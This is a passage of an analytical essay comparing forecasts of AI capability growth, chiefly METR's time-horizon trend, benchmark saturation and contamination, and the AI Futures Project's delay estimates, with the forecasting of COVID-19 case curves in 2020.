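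The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause in AI research, used its model of AI development to estimate the effects of these measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait for every new model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

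A one-time delay of six weeks gains less time than a 14-day waiting period for every new model. Research continues during the six weeks, so the January run can start with better methods than the November run would have had. The waiting period recurs with each model, which slows growth much as a longer generation interval does in an epidemic. Its effect is still modest, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays ASI by 37 days.

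Like the no-lockdown scenarios of 2020, these projections can't be checked, because nobody will see what would have happened if Anthropic had started its run on time. Both sets of figures come from one model, so their rough agreement adds little. They also assume that the waits hold throughout, but so far only one company has promised a wait, as an experiment. Lifland's comparison between the two measures is probably sounder than the number of days for either, since it depends less on the details of the model.

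### How long would a slowdown stay hidden?

If progress slowed in January 2027, whether through delays like these or a shortage of chips, outsiders would learn about it late. A company has to finish training a model, test it and release it. METR then needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate it, and often takes far longer to publish. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that on 6 October 2026 the latest update logged on METR's time-horizon page was from 8 May. At that point the page listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a measurement. A reasonable guess for the delay between a change inside a company and a published score is half a year, and it could easily be longer.

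The change then has to be larger than the noise. METR's intervals have usually run to about a factor of two in each direction. Suppose the horizon had been doubling every four months and now doubles every eight. After eight months it would have doubled instead of quadrupled, so it takes eight months for the gap to become as large as the usual uncertainty. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because a task set that is too easy inflates all their horizons, so a careful analyst might detect the slowdown a little sooner. With both delays, a slowdown that began in January 2027 might become clear in the first half of 2028.

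Anthropic's six-week delay will never show up in this way. Even if it set capability back by the full six weeks, it would lower the horizon by only about 20%, and a three-day delay would lower it by less than 2%.

At a four-month doubling time, a half-year lag covers one and a half doublings of AI progress, or less than threefold growth, compared with three doublings in the European epidemic. But AI provides fewer data points, because a record-setting model arrives only every month or two, while Italy reported a new count every evening.

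So far, slower growth in the inputs to AI has not predicted slower progress in the way that hospital admissions predict deaths. Growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year after 2023, yet time horizons grew faster over the same period. The leading companies were taking a larger share of the chips and had found a new use for them in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that several measures of capability accelerated around the time these models arrived in 2024.

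The trend in public scores can also change when the pace of capability progress hasn't. METR's page covers public models, so if companies begin to hold back their best systems for longer, the trend in its scores will flatten. The UK's case count similarly understated growth once the country stopped testing people outside hospital.

### When the test changes

In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 with no new models added. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and prefers them. Changes to China's case definition likewise steepened its case curve in January 2020, though METR recalculated many of its old figures and China's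 health authorities did not.

An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, just as a constant ascertainment rate doesn't change the doubling time of COVID-19 cases. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human working times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the slope would be wrong.

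The long tasks are the weakest part of the measurement. The January set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them, and the times for the rest are estimates. METR has since warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, and the leading models had reached that range by the spring of 2026. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, its time horizon depends on a handful of tasks.

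Scores on ordinary tests reach their ceiling more abruptly. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Later models can gain at most 2.4 points, so a chart of the scores will form an S-curve however fast mathematical ability is growing. A shortage of COVID-19 tests may have flattened Japan's case count in the same way in early 2020.

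Contamination raises scores instead. In 2025, METR checked its own trend against SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and found an even shorter doubling time of under three months. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training. It also said that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination inflates a model's score and faulty tests lower it, and the size of either effect can change from one model to the next.

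A subtler version of this affects every test that a computer can mark. Companies train models on tasks that can be marked automatically, so models improve fastest on those tasks. METR says it is hard to build a gradable test that doesn't overestimate performance on real work, because its tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones companies use for training.

METR's newest measurements address both problems. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on tests of public models, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were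 still growing exponentially. But METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So a bend in a future chart may only mean that the tests now include work that models are bad at. A forecaster would have to fit separate curves to the old and new kinds of task, as a forecast of German deaths needed a separate curve for the oldest people.

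### No equation behind the line

The SIR equation shows why an epidemic grows exponentially and what would change its growth rate. A forecaster who heard in March 2020 that Italy was closing its schools could therefore tell that growth would slow.

METR fits an exponential because it matched the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. That is a sound reason to use the curve, but it doesn't explain why the growth is exponential or what would stop it. The shape also depends on the scale, and progress that looks exponential in hours of human work can look linear in index points. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Infection forecasts didn't have this problem, because infections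 and hospital patients are counted in people.

People who do propose mechanisms disagree about the direction of the next break. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Once that stage takes up a sizeable share of all compute, its share can't keep rising as quickly, and its compute can grow only as fast as the total. This is a saturation argument with a measurable limit. Cotra's argument about AI speeding up research implies faster growth. Both could be right, and the trend in 2027 would then depend on which effect comes first.

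The ceiling is also unknown. An epidemic can't infect more people than there are, but the time horizon may have no maximum, because an AI that could do anything a person can do, over any period, would have an infinite one. METR's researchers think this is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but there is little data on how much faster. In the AI Futures Project's model, the assumption about this speedup can move the arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

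Data on the recent pace will stay scarce because each new point requires a new record-setting model. METR's January figures include eleven such models. Italy's health ministry had published as many daily counts by 2 March 2020, a week before the national lockdown.
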